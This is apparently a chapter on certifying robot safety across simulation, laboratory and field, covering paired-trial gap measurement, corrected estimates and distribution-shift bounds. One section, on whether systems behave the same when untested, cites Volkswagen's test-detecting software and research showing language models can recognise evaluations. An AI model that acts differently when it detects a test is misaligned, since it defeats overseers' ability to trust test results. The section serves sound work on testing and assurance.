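Farm robots offer some of the few comparisons between simulation, laboratory and field. The pepper-picking robot in *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026) succeeded in 92.3% of simulated trials but in only 30 of 47 trials (64%) on a physical test stand. In 13 of the 17 failures, the cutter missed the stalk by a small vertical distance. The robot had not yet been tested outside the laboratory, so greenhouse trials may well reveal further problems.

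*Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting* (2026) reports that a lettuce harvester's controller, trained in simulation, brought the arm to 136 of 144 cutting points (94.4%) in a greenhouse. But only 108 lettuces (75%) reached the basket, because the robot failed to cut some plants and dropped others. An accurate certificate for reaching the target would not have covered most of the failed harvests.

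Field results are not always worse than laboratory results. The orchard robot in *RoMu4o* (2025) grasped leaves in 63% of 75 attempts on magnolias in the laboratory and 70% of 56 attempts on pistachio trees in the field. With so few attempts, the seven-point difference could be due to chance. The pistachio leaves may also have been easier to grasp.

None of these studies measured how often the robots endangered people. They show that success rates can fall by a third, stay about the same or depend on a step that the laboratory left out, and a tester cannot tell from the laboratory result alone which to expect.

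### When simulation predicts real results well

Some simulators predict real performance closely. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes one for objects that are hard to simulate, such as a plush toy and a rope. The researchers scanned the scene with a phone to reproduce its appearance, then modelled each soft object as many small masses connected by springs. They adjusted the stiffness until the model moved like the real object in a video.

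The team ran several versions of four kinds of policy in the simulator and on a real robot arm, from matching starting positions. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.94 for packing the toy, 0.90 for threading the rope through a clip and 0.92 for pushing a T-shaped block, where 1 would mean that the two rates lie on a straight line. With IsaacLab, a widely used simulator, the correlation was only 0.24 for the rope and 0.65 for the block. Appearance also mattered, as the correlation for the block fell from 0.92 to 0.53 without a step that matched the simulator's colours to those of the robot's cameras.

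Video-generating neural networks have done even better at predicting real results. They predict how a scene will develop as the robot acts, and a language model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real results across eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six, each with 90 matched sessions.

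In RoboDojo, however, Chen and colleagues found that policies' rankings in simulation only partly matched their rankings on real robots, although the tasks in the two settings differed. Varying the background, lighting and clutter within the simulation cut the best policy's score from 21.98 to 1.57 out of 100, a drop that testing in a single standard scene would not have revealed.

High correlations between simulated and real results are good evidence that a simulator can help developers choose between policies. For that purpose, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking whether the simulator ranks policies correctly and whether the policies fail under the same kinds of change in simulation as in reality. A safety certificate requires the failure rate of one particular policy, and correlation provides little information about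 that rate.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates does not reveal constant errors. If a simulator overstated every success rate by ten percentage points, the correlation would still be 1. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on simulated tests of surgical robots, therefore also reports the average difference between simulated and real success rates.

Correlation also depends mainly on large differences between policies. Suppose five policies have real success rates of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 99%. The simulator gets the first four exactly right and gives the fifth 99.99%. The correlation is above 0.999, but the simulator understates the failure rate of the best policy, the only one anyone would certify, by a factor of 100.

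These comparisons also include too few real trials to detect rare failures. Zhang and colleagues used 16 to 27 episodes for each version of a policy. Even if all 27 succeeded, the true failure probability could be as high as 10.5%. After 90 sessions without a failure, it could still be as high as 3.3%. If glare on a wet floor causes a failure once in a thousand runs, and the simulator has no wet floors, the simulated and real trials will probably both miss it. Extending the comparison to rare failures would take thousands of real trials, or a measured limit on how far the two settings can differ.

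### Does the system behave the same when nobody is testing it?

A system can also respond to the test itself, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, from diesel cars on American roads. Two Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, had met the legal limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre on a laboratory's rolling road. In normal traffic, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A diesel car from another maker mostly stayed within the limit on the same kinds of trip, so driving conditions alone did not explain the difference.

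The United States Environmental Protection Agency announced the cause in September 2015. Software in the cars detected laboratory tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On a rolling road, for instance, the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests and reduced them in ordinary driving. More laboratory tests would have given the same good result. Measurements of the cars in traffic revealed the discrepancy.

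Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote that software, which needed only a few simple signals to detect a test. Language models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

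This evidence comes mainly from software that works with text, and a system that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. The evidence applies most directly to robots controlled by a language model, like the household agents in *HomeLoop*. In a motion-capture hall, where everyone wears markers and the same person walks past forty times, such a robot would have plenty of clues that it was being tested. There is much less reason to suspect that a network that only turns camera images into steering commands represents the idea of a test. It can still behave differently outside the laboratory because it learned from the laboratory's floor and walls, as the small car did.

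Testers can reduce the risk that a system behaves differently under test by making trials look like ordinary work, for example by testing a hospital robot on a real ward without signalling the test to its software. They can also compare its behaviour with and without the obvious signs of a test. But *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that no finite record of clean tests can rule out behaviour that stays hidden until testing ends.

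## Can the gap between laboratory and field be measured and subtracted?

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves on real hardware in the same scenario. Engineers can measure it with paired trials, running the robot through each scenario once in simulation and once on hardware. Suppose a person crosses in front of the delivery robot at 1.2 m/s, and the robot stays 0.95 m away in the simulator but only 0.80 m away on the ward. The shortfall in this pair is 0.15 m. If the testers know how large the shortfall can get, they can require that much extra clearance in the simulator.

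Suppose they draw 59 scenarios at random from the ward's mix, run each in both settings, and find a largest shortfall of 0.20 m. Since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%, the formula for failure-free trials gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of comparable field runs fall short by no more than 0.20 m. If the robot keeps at least 0.80 m in every simulated scenario, those runs keep at least

$$0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60 \text{ m}.$$

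"Comparable" means drawn from the same mix as the 59. The remaining 5% of runs could end at any distance, and on a ward with 200 crossings a day that is up to ten a day. Reducing the 5% to 0.1% would take 2,995 paired trials, none with a larger shortfall. A direct field test would need about as many. The 0.80 m also needs evidence. If it comes from 3,000 random simulated runs, it holds for 99.9% of scenarios with 95% confidence, so the 0.60 m holds for 94.9% of field runs with 90% confidence.

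For one robot on one ward, subtracting the gap gives no better bound on clearance than the 59 field runs alone. The robot kept at least 0.60 m in each of those runs, because its simulated clearance was at least 0.80 m and the shortfall was at most 0.20 m. By the same calculation, 95% of future runs will have at least the smallest clearance seen in the 59, which may have been more than 0.60 m. Pairing helps only if the testers can reuse the measured gap, for instance after a software update. But the shortfall over a whole crossing depends on how the robot drives, so new braking software could change it.

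### A robot dog on four surfaces

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, subtract the gap in its simplest form. They gave a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, a walking speed and scored how well it kept to it. The score was positive if the robot did not overshoot too far in the first half second and stayed close to the commanded speed for the next second. Their bound is

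$$\text{lowest real score} \ \ge\ \text{lowest simulated score} - \text{largest gap},$$

where each score is an average over repeated runs at the same commanded speed. A search program chose which speeds to try, based on the results so far. The bound covers every speed in the range, provided that the scores vary smoothly with speed and that the testers set a correct limit on how sharply they can change.

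The lowest simulated score was 0.014, a narrow pass. Subtracting the largest gap measured in the laboratory, 0.105, gave a guaranteed minimum real score of −0.091. The robot did fail in the laboratory, where its worst score was −0.045, although a negative guarantee doesn't prove that a robot will fail. Akella and colleagues suspect that the battery was losing voltage, which the simulator had not reproduced.

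They then repeated the measurement outdoors on grass, sand and a stone ramp. The gap was largest on the ramp, at 0.127, and nobody could have calculated that figure from the laboratory gap. A robot with a simulated score of 0.12 would pass if the laboratory gap were subtracted from its score but fail if the ramp gap were.

### Adding the gap to the simulator

A second paper by the same team makes the gap reusable by measuring it over a fraction of a second instead of a whole run. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, worked with a quadruped and with the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech whose small wheeled robots researchers can operate remotely. Their simulator treats both machines as a unicycle, a point with a position and a heading that moves exactly as commanded. The procedure has five steps:

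1. Send the robot to a random place, stop it within 0.1 m of the target, and record where it is.
2. Give it a random speed and turning rate. After one step of the simulator's clock (0.033 seconds for the Robotarium, 0.1 for the quadruped), compare its actual position and heading with the prediction.
3. Repeat this $N$ times and take the largest difference, $\Lambda$.
4. Add a random disturbance $d_j$ of size up to $\Lambda$ to every simulated step, so that $x_{j+1} = \hat f(x_j, u_j) + d_j$, where $\hat f$ is the original simulator, $x_j$ the state and $u_j$ the command.
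5. Test the controller in random scenarios in this harsher simulator, and adjust it until it passes.

Because the commands are random, the measured gap is not specific to any one controller. Its reliability follows from the formula used for the 59 pairs. With 600 observations on the Robotarium, $\Lambda$ was 0.198, and we can be 95% confident that at least 99.5% of random steps have a smaller gap. The team's full set of 2,400 observations confirmed this limit. With 100 observations on the quadruped, the corresponding share was 97%.

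The controllers had to steer each machine to a goal without hitting anything. The Robotarium scenarios had ten fixed obstacles and three other robots that moved unpredictably, and the quadruped's had five fixed obstacles. For each machine, the team tried at least ten sets of controllers before choosing one that was safe in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, with 95% confidence. Establishing this takes about 300 runs without a failure. Selecting one set from so many would normally weaken that confidence, but 20,000 further simulated scenarios supported the result.

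The chosen controllers then ran on the hardware without adjustment. All 40 random tests on the Robotarium and all ten on the quadruped succeeded. These results are consistent with the 99% claim, but there were too few tests to confirm it, since the true failure probability could still be as high as 7.2% on the Robotarium and 26% on the quadruped.

The 99% figure does not mathematically transfer to the hardware either, because the limit on the gap applies to single steps. As with one-step certificates, the probabilities multiply, so 99.5% per step falls to 37% over a scenario of 200 independent steps. The random places and commands may also differ from the situations the controller usually encounters.

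Random disturbances can also understate a gap that always points the same way. Suppose a worn wheel pulls a robot 1 cm to the left at every step. After 100 steps without correction, the robot is 1 m off course. In the simulator, random disturbances of up to 1 cm to either side largely cancel, leaving the robot typically about 6 cm off after 100 steps. A controller that steers back will reduce both errors, but the simulated test is still easier. Testers can avoid this by having a search program choose the worst disturbance at each step, or by using a barrier certificate to prove that no disturbance within the limit leads to a collision.

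In the Robotarium experiment, the size of the disturbances may have compensated for their randomness. The allowance of 0.198 combines metres and radians. In one step the simulated robot can move less than 0.007 m and turn by about 0.10 radians, so the allowance was nearly twice its largest possible movement. A controller that tolerates disturbances this large has a wide safety margin, but on a crowded ward the same allowance might leave the robot no permissible path.

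### A gap that depends on the situation

A single worst-case number is wasteful if the simulator is accurate most of the time. The delivery robot might deviate by 1 cm when it drives slowly in a straight line and by 10 cm when it turns fast, and a limit of 10 cm everywhere would keep it out of narrow passages that it can handle. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the limit vary with the state $x$ and the command $u$. For each state variable $i$, such as position or heading, they look for a function $\gamma_i$ with

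$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_w\,\hat f_i(x,u,w) - f_i(x,u)\,\bigr| \le \gamma_i(x,u).$$

Here $f$ is a simple mathematical model, $\hat f$ is a detailed simulator with random noise $w$ (such as sensor noise), and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over that noise.

To find $\gamma_i$, the team covers the range of states with closely spaced points. At each point they try every command, repeat the simulator step many times (1,000 in the main example), and compare the average outcome with the model. An optimisation program then fits a formula that lies above all the measured differences. They add one allowance for states between the points and another for estimating an average from a limited number of runs.

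The guarantee requires a finite list of commands, a known limit on how much the noise makes outcomes vary, and a Lipschitz constant, the sensitivity limit also used to extend a certificate between test points. The team estimated the last two from data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target among obstacles. A controller based on their earlier method, which ignored the noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. A controller using the new gap functions had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The paper gives the guarantee a probability of 95.95%, but its formula gives only about 57% with the reported position noise limit of 0.007, so one of the published numbers may be a misprint.

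Letting the gap vary made little difference in this example. The limit on the position gap was about 0.112 and changed by roughly 1% over the whole range of speeds. For a simulated pendulum, the limit on the gap in swinging speed varied more, from about 0.11 to 0.13. Letting the gap vary should help more with a machine that is much harder to predict in some situations than in others.

The guarantee also covers only the average path. Suppose the delivery robot stops 0.9 m from a person in half of its runs and 0.3 m in the other half. The average of 0.6 m satisfies the 0.5 m rule, although half the runs violate it. The TurtleBot's clean record is encouraging on this point, but it is an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem.

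Finally, the comparison is between two computations, a simple model and a more detailed simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality, and leave measurements on real machines to future work. Their functions allow a controller to be transferred safely from the model to the simulator, but moving it from the simulator to the ward still requires paired trials.

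*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the disagreement among simulators with randomly varied physics as a proxy for the unmeasured gap, without paired trials. This can work if reality resembles at least some of the simulators, but if none of them includes a wet floor, their predictions may agree and still be wrong.

### Correcting an average

Testers who want a robot's average success rate don't need the largest gap. They can estimate the simulator's average error from a few paired trials and correct a large number of simulated results by that amount. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version of this SureSim. They simulate $n+N$ scenarios and choose $n$ of them at random to run on the real robot as well. With $Y_i$ for the real score and $S_i$ for the simulated score in scenario $i$, the estimate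 is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - S_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} S_i.$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of all simulated scenarios. In the 60 paired scenarios, it succeeds in 88% of the simulated runs and 80% of the real ones. The simulator overestimates success by eight percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 82%. This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, because the paired trials measure its error. SureSim then computes a confidence interval that is valid for small numbers of trials.

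The team tested it on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or in a box. They had about 120 real objects with computer models made from photographs, and up to 2,100 further objects that existed only in simulation. One control program, a diffusion policy, had learned to pick up a single object, a tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that the team had trained further on seven objects. Each test used 60 paired trials:

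| Program | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The two columns of variances explain the savings. Simulation helps only if the differences $Y_i - S_i$ vary less than the real scores $Y_i$. Otherwise, the corrected estimate is more uncertain than a plain average of the real trials. Even in the best case, more simulation helps only up to a point. With the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval by 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. After that, uncertainty about the simulator's error limits further narrowing, and only more paired trials can reduce that uncertainty.

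Simulation did not reduce the amount of real-world testing needed in the case where the robot performed best. With the three easier starting positions, π0 averaged 0.983 out of 1 in real trials. These scores hardly varied, so the simulator had little to predict, and its errors only added noise.

A robot fit for certification will usually be in the same position. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, and each run counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of its real scores is about 0.001. The variance of the differences is roughly the share of runs in which simulator and reality disagree. The simulator therefore saves real trials only if it predicts the outcome correctly in more than 999 runs out of 1,000. A simulator in which the robot never fails saves none, because it is wrong exactly as often as the real robot fails. SureSim is therefore a good way to measure a robot that succeeds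 80% of the time, but it is of little use for proving that a robot fails less than 0.1% of the time.

The guarantee also requires all scenarios to come from the same mix. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because their extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. They removed objects without a real counterpart, such as plates. The result is an average over the mix, so it gives no assurance about any particular object.

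### What paired trials require in the field

Testers can easily run the same scenario twice in a controlled arena. On a ward, they would have to record a real person crossing the robot's path and reconstruct the encounter in the simulator. The simulated person follows the recorded path whatever the simulated robot does. If the simulated robot brakes later than the real one did, a real person might have stepped aside, but the simulated person keeps walking. The measured gap then includes an error from the reconstruction.

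Chance also affects the comparison. Badithela and colleagues note that repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently, because small changes in lighting or placement matter. They started both versions of the control program from the same random seed and, for each real run, averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions. Averaging works for estimating a mean. It would be a mistake for setting a worst-case allowance if the certificate relied on single simulated runs, because the pairs would no longer show how far a single simulated run can be from a real one.

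The field measurements must also be trustworthy. Akella and colleagues could read the true state of both machines, which is not normally possible in a hospital corridor. If the ward's tracking can be wrong by 0.05 m, the guaranteed clearance in the opening example drops from 0.60 m to 0.55 m.

A new condition requires new pairs. If the 59 scenarios all took place on dry floors, the 0.20 m allowance does not apply to wet floors, and neither do the corrections and gap functions described above. Testers can assume that the allowance still holds on wet floors, but they have not measured it there.

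### One fidelity score can hide the channel that matters

The measured gap can be small because two errors cancel. Suppose the simulated robot detects people 0.2 m earlier than the real one but takes 0.2 m longer to stop. Both stop at the same distance from the person, so the measured gap is zero. In a dim corridor, the real robot detects people 1 m later than in good light. If the simulated robot detects them only 0.5 m later, the real robot stops 0.5 m closer to the person than the simulation predicts.

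Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue in *AI Sandboxes* that testers should validate each "channel" separately. A channel is one respect in which the simulator must match reality, such as camera images, laser returns, timing or contact forces. A realistic picture of a robot hand gripping an object, for example, is no evidence that the simulated force is right. *AI Sandboxes* warns that a claim about the fidelity of a whole platform can hide poor fidelity in the one channel on which safety depends.

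Their framework grades evidence on 15 dimensions as absent, weak, moderate or strong. For a given claim, testers first decide which dimensions it needs, and the claim then gets the lowest grade among them:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d\,\in\,\text{Rel}(D)} e(d),$$

where $D$ is the claim, $\text{Rel}(D)$ the set of dimensions it needs and $e(d)$ the grade of each. One of the paper's worked examples is a robot arm that does well in simulation and is meant to work next to people. Paired trials of ordinary tasks raise the evidence for transfer to the real robot to "moderate". If nobody has checked contact forces and reaction times, these remain "weak", and so does the claim that the arm is safe around people. More simulated runs would not change the grade.

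The grades are the three researchers' judgments, and the examples are hypothetical. Singh and colleagues say that the rule doesn't give a probability of safety, and that strong grades throughout would not prove a claim. Its practical use is to show the testers what to measure next, which an average can't do. If a simulator scored 95 out of 100 each for camera images, timing and laser returns, but 35 for floor grip, its average would be 80, even though it would be unfit for testing how the delivery robot brakes.

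Separate channels can also be easier to measure than whole crossings. The testers can measure the robot's stopping distance on the ward's floor at night, with nobody near it, and its detection distance with a parked robot and a volunteer. Suppose that in 59 random pairs of each kind, the real robot needs at most 0.15 m more than the simulated one to stop, and detects people at most 0.10 m later. An allowance of 0.25 m then covers both errors together in at least 90% of runs, with at least 90% confidence, if no third channel contributes. This is larger than the 0.20 m allowance from whole crossings, because the two errors may seldom be at their worst together. But if the hospital changes its floor polish, the testers only have to repeat the stopping tests.

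## How far can a certificate be stretched to a different mix of conditions?

Testers can account for a new floor polish by repeating the stopping tests. If the floor, the robot and the people are the same as in the hall, and the ward only has more crowded crossings, they can calculate a new failure limit from the trials they already have.

### Reweighting the trials

Let $t(x)$ be the share of trials in condition $x$, $d(x)$ the share of deployment in that condition, and $w(x) = d(x)/t(x)$ the condition's weight. If the robot's failure probability in each condition, $F(x)$, is the same in both places, then its overall failure probability in deployment is

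$$p_d = \sum_x t(x)\,w(x)\,F(x) \;\le\; w_{\max}\, p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the failure probability in the tests. If no condition becomes more than five times as common, the 0.1% limit rises to 0.5% at most. On the ward where three people cross at once in 60% of crossings, compared with 10% in the hall, the largest weight is six and the limit is 0.6%. The true rate may be much lower. The limit allows for the possibility that every failure the 3,000 trials could have missed occurs in crossings with three people.

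Reliability engineers call the mix of conditions an operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) derived a conservative confidence limit for systems whose test profile differs from their profile in use, and examined what testers can claim when they are unsure of the second one. For a campaign without failures, the argument above leads to a simple rule. With $n(x)$ trials in condition $x$, the limit at 95% confidence is about

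$$3 \cdot \max_x \frac{d(x)}{n(x)}.$$

About 300 of the robot's trials involved three people, so the limit is again 3 × 0.6/300 = 0.6%. Testers can also use the rule to choose which trials to add. Another 1,500 clean trials with three people would bring the limit back to 0.1%, with half as many trials as a new campaign would need.

Reweighting is cheaper for averages, such as the mean perception error. By the usual approximation, the 3,000 trials are then worth

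$$\frac{n}{\sum_x t(x)\,w(x)^2} = \frac{3000}{0.1 \times 6^2 + 0.9 \times 0.44^2} \approx 794$$

trials drawn from the ward's own mix.

Reweighting works only for a change in how often each condition occurs. If "three people" meant three walking volunteers in the hall but often includes someone in a wheelchair on the ward, $F(x)$ is different and no weight can correct for it. Weights also can't correct for a factor that nobody recorded, such as dim light. The weights themselves can be wrong too. If three people cross in 80% of the ward's crossings rather than 60%, the limit is 0.8%.

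### A condition nobody tested

A condition that never came up in the tests has $t(x) = 0$, so its weight is infinite. Suppose 2% of the robot's crossings take place in such a condition and the rest follow the hall's mix. The robot might fail every time in the new condition, so the best available limit is

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 100\% \approx 2.1\%.$$

Almost all of this comes from not knowing how the system performs in one crossing in fifty. If the testers can stage the condition, only 60 clean trials in it would bring the limit back to about 0.1% by the rule above, because 60 is 2% of 3,000. But they must first know that the condition exists, which is the difficult part.

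### Guarantees for every mix within a distance

Testers who cannot list the conditions of use can assume that the distribution of conditions in deployment is within a certain distance of the test distribution. They then calculate the highest failure probability over all distributions within that distance. Engineers call such a guarantee distributionally robust, and it depends on how they measure the distance.

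The total variation distance between a test distribution $P$ and a deployment distribution $Q$ is

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Failure is an event, so its probability can rise by at most this distance.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

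is the average over deployment of the logarithm of the weight. If the failure probability in the tests is $p$, the highest possible value in deployment is the $q$ above $p$ that solves

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = KL(Q\,\|\,P).$$

A divergence of 0.01 can increase a low failure probability by a much larger factor than a high one. It can raise a probability of 0.1% to about 0.8%, but 50% only to 57%.

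Here is what each approach makes of three changes, starting from a limit of 0.1%:

| Change from hall to ward | Reweighting | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings with three people rise from 10% to 14.5% | 0.145% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Crossings with three people rise from 10% to 60% | 0.6% | 50.1% | 18% |
| 2% of crossings are in a new condition | 2.1% | 2.1% | No limit |

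Reweighting gives much lower limits in the first two rows because the testers know which condition became more common. A distance measures only the size of the change, so the limit must allow for the possibility that the entire change is toward cases where the robot fails. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if deployment contains anything absent from the tests.

One advantage of distances over weights is that testers can apply them to complete recorded runs instead of conditions. The guarantee then also covers changes in how the robot perceives or brakes, as long as the distribution of runs stays within the specified distance of the tested one.

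### Conformal limits with room for a shift

Ordinary conformal prediction fails when the next error comes from a different distribution than the past ones. With total variation, the repair is simple. The 97th smallest of 99 past errors is a 97% limit on the next error from the same distribution. If deployment is within a total variation distance of 0.02, the same value is still a 95% limit. In general, for a permitted failure probability $\delta$ and a distance $\tau$, the testers take the error with rank

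$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\tau) \rceil.$$

If $\tau$ is at least $\delta$, this rank exceeds the number of past errors, however many there are, so the method gives no finite limit. A 99.9% guarantee therefore requires a total variation distance below 0.001.

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use this rule to find a region that a system's whole path will stay inside. They train a neural network on simulated runs to predict the path from the starting state. On fresh simulated runs, they scale the prediction errors so that position and speed are comparable, then record the largest error in each run. They then widen the predicted region by the robust conformal limit on that error.

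They tested the method on a four-rotor drone with 12 state variables, hovering for five seconds, and on the time-reversed van der Pol oscillator, a standard unstable system. The "real" system was in each case another simulation with more noise. These are the shares of shifted runs whose error stayed within the limit:

| System | Allowed distance | Estimated distance | Guarantee | Ordinary limit | Robust limit |
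|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Drone, more noise | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The robust limit met its guarantee every time, and the ordinary limit always fell short. For the drone, using the robust limit made no visible difference to the final region because other approximations had already made it wide. The region contained all 10,000 test runs with either limit. For the oscillator, the region contained 95.9% of runs with the robust limit and 56.5% with the ordinary one.

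The guarantees of 70% to 80% are far below what a certificate for a hospital would need. Hashemi and colleagues also chose the allowed distance first, then adjusted the noise to stay within it. To check the distance, they compared 300,000 runs of the original system with 300,000 of the shifted one. An operator with that many runs from deployment could measure the robot's failure rate and would have little need for a distance.

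### Wasserstein distance and the system's sensitivity

Total variation does not account for how similar two conditions are. If everyone in the hall walked at exactly 1.0 m/s and everyone on the ward at exactly 1.1 m/s, the two mixes would not overlap, so the total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite.

The Wasserstein distance would be only 0.1 m/s. Picture the test mix as a pile of sand that somebody has to reshape into the deployment mix. The distance is the smallest average distance that the sand must travel:

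$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing test cases $z$ with deployment cases $z'$.

A short move is harmless only if the robot's behaviour cannot change much over it, so testers also need the sensitivity limit $L$. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, use a standard result for a loss $\ell$ that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For every deployment distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the tests,

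$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \rho L.$$

If the robot's clearance changes by at most 2 m for each 1 m/s of walking speed, the shift of 0.1 m/s can reduce its average clearance by no more than 0.2 m. In this framework, that rate limit, $L$, depends on the controller, so a designer can reduce the possible loss by choosing a less sensitive one. For a neural network that steers from camera images, any value of $L$ is as hard to justify for a shift in conditions as it is between two test points.

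The inequality doesn't apply directly to failures, because a run switches abruptly from pass to fail at 0.5 m and that switch has no finite $L$. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, solve this by counting near misses as failures. They assume that every case moves by at most $\beta$, which is stricter than a limit on the average. With $h$ for the safety margin, negative in a failure,

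$$\Pr_Q(h < 0) \le \Pr_P(h \le L\beta).$$

For the delivery robot, $L\beta$ is 0.2 m, so the testers count every trial with a clearance of 0.7 m or less. If none of the 3,000 trials came that close, the 0.1% limit carries over to the ward. If ten did, the limit for the ward rises to 0.57%, even though no trial failed.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, assume only that the average move is at most $\mu$. At most a share $\mu/R$ of cases can then move further than a chosen distance $R$. They build a region that still contains the system's path when the path moves by up to $R$, and add $\mu/R$ to the probability of leaving it. To keep this addition to 0.1 percentage points, $R$ must be at least a thousand times $\mu$, which would usually make the region too wide to be useful.

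### Tests of the Wasserstein methods

Testers can avoid $L$ for prediction errors by measuring the distance between the errors themselves. If no error grows by more than 3 cm, a 12 cm conformal limit becomes 15 cm. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses such a margin in a planner for a vehicle that has to change lanes around two moving obstacles. The planner predicts where the obstacles will go and keeps the vehicle out of a zone around each prediction.

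To keep the margin small, the team first brings the calibration data closer to current conditions. The vehicle briefly observes the obstacles to measure their average sideways speed. A generative neural network then produces 500 to 1,000 artificial prediction errors typical of that speed, and the planner computes its limit from them. The margin then only has to cover the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones.

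The researchers created ten shifted environments in the ORCA simulator, with slightly faster obstacles heading for different places, and used five of them to train the network. The target was for obstacles to stay inside their predicted zones in 90% of runs. When the vehicle planned only at the start, calibration on the original data led to frequent safety violations, and using artificial errors without a margin still led to some. With a margin, the planner met the target in all ten environments and was almost always safe. Continual replanning also reduced collisions in the versions without a margin, even where obstacles left their zones more often than the target allowed, so a safe record in such a test is weak evidence that the limit is correct.

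The planner took less than half a second per step. That is fast for this kind of calculation, but the simulated vehicle's control step lasts only an eighth of a second.

Cherenson and colleagues built a safety filter that lets a fast controller drive for as long as possible and then switches to a cautious backup. At each decision, the filter simulates many futures for each possible switching time and counts how many come within a margin $L\beta$ of failure. It uses these counts to compute an upper limit on the failure probability, then picks the latest switching time that keeps this limit within the target.

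On a simulated vehicle that could not stop, the filter kept 96% of 25 runs safe, compared with 4% to 28% for four other methods. For two of those methods, a run counted as unsafe whenever the software found no solution, so not all of their unsafe runs were collisions. On a simulated racing car, the filter raised the share of safe half-laps from 76% to 92% and lowered the average speed by about 1 m/s. On a simulated F-16 flying through a canyon, it raised the share of safe flights from 40% to 88%.

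The jet's result is a large improvement, but it missed the filter's target of 95%. If each flight had a 95% chance of being safe, six or more failures in 50 flights would occur less than 5% of the time. The theorem covers each decision separately, and small risks add up over a flight. The theorem also assumes a verified backup controller, but the team designed the backups for the car and the jet by hand without a formal proof.

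Pantazis and Chong tested their bound on a simple simulated system with two state variables. They built the region from 1,000 paths and checked it on 3,000 others with slightly different starting points and about 5% more spread in the noise, repeating this five times. The share of paths that left the region stayed below the bound for all three region shapes they tried.

### Where the distance comes from

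In most of these tests, the researchers created the shift, so they could make sure the distance was correct. Pantazis and Chong derived their distance, 0.0243, from the two distributions they had chosen. For the vehicle that could not stop, Cherenson and colleagues moved every noise sample by exactly $\beta$. They set $\beta$ to 0.25 for the racing car and 1.0 for the jet.

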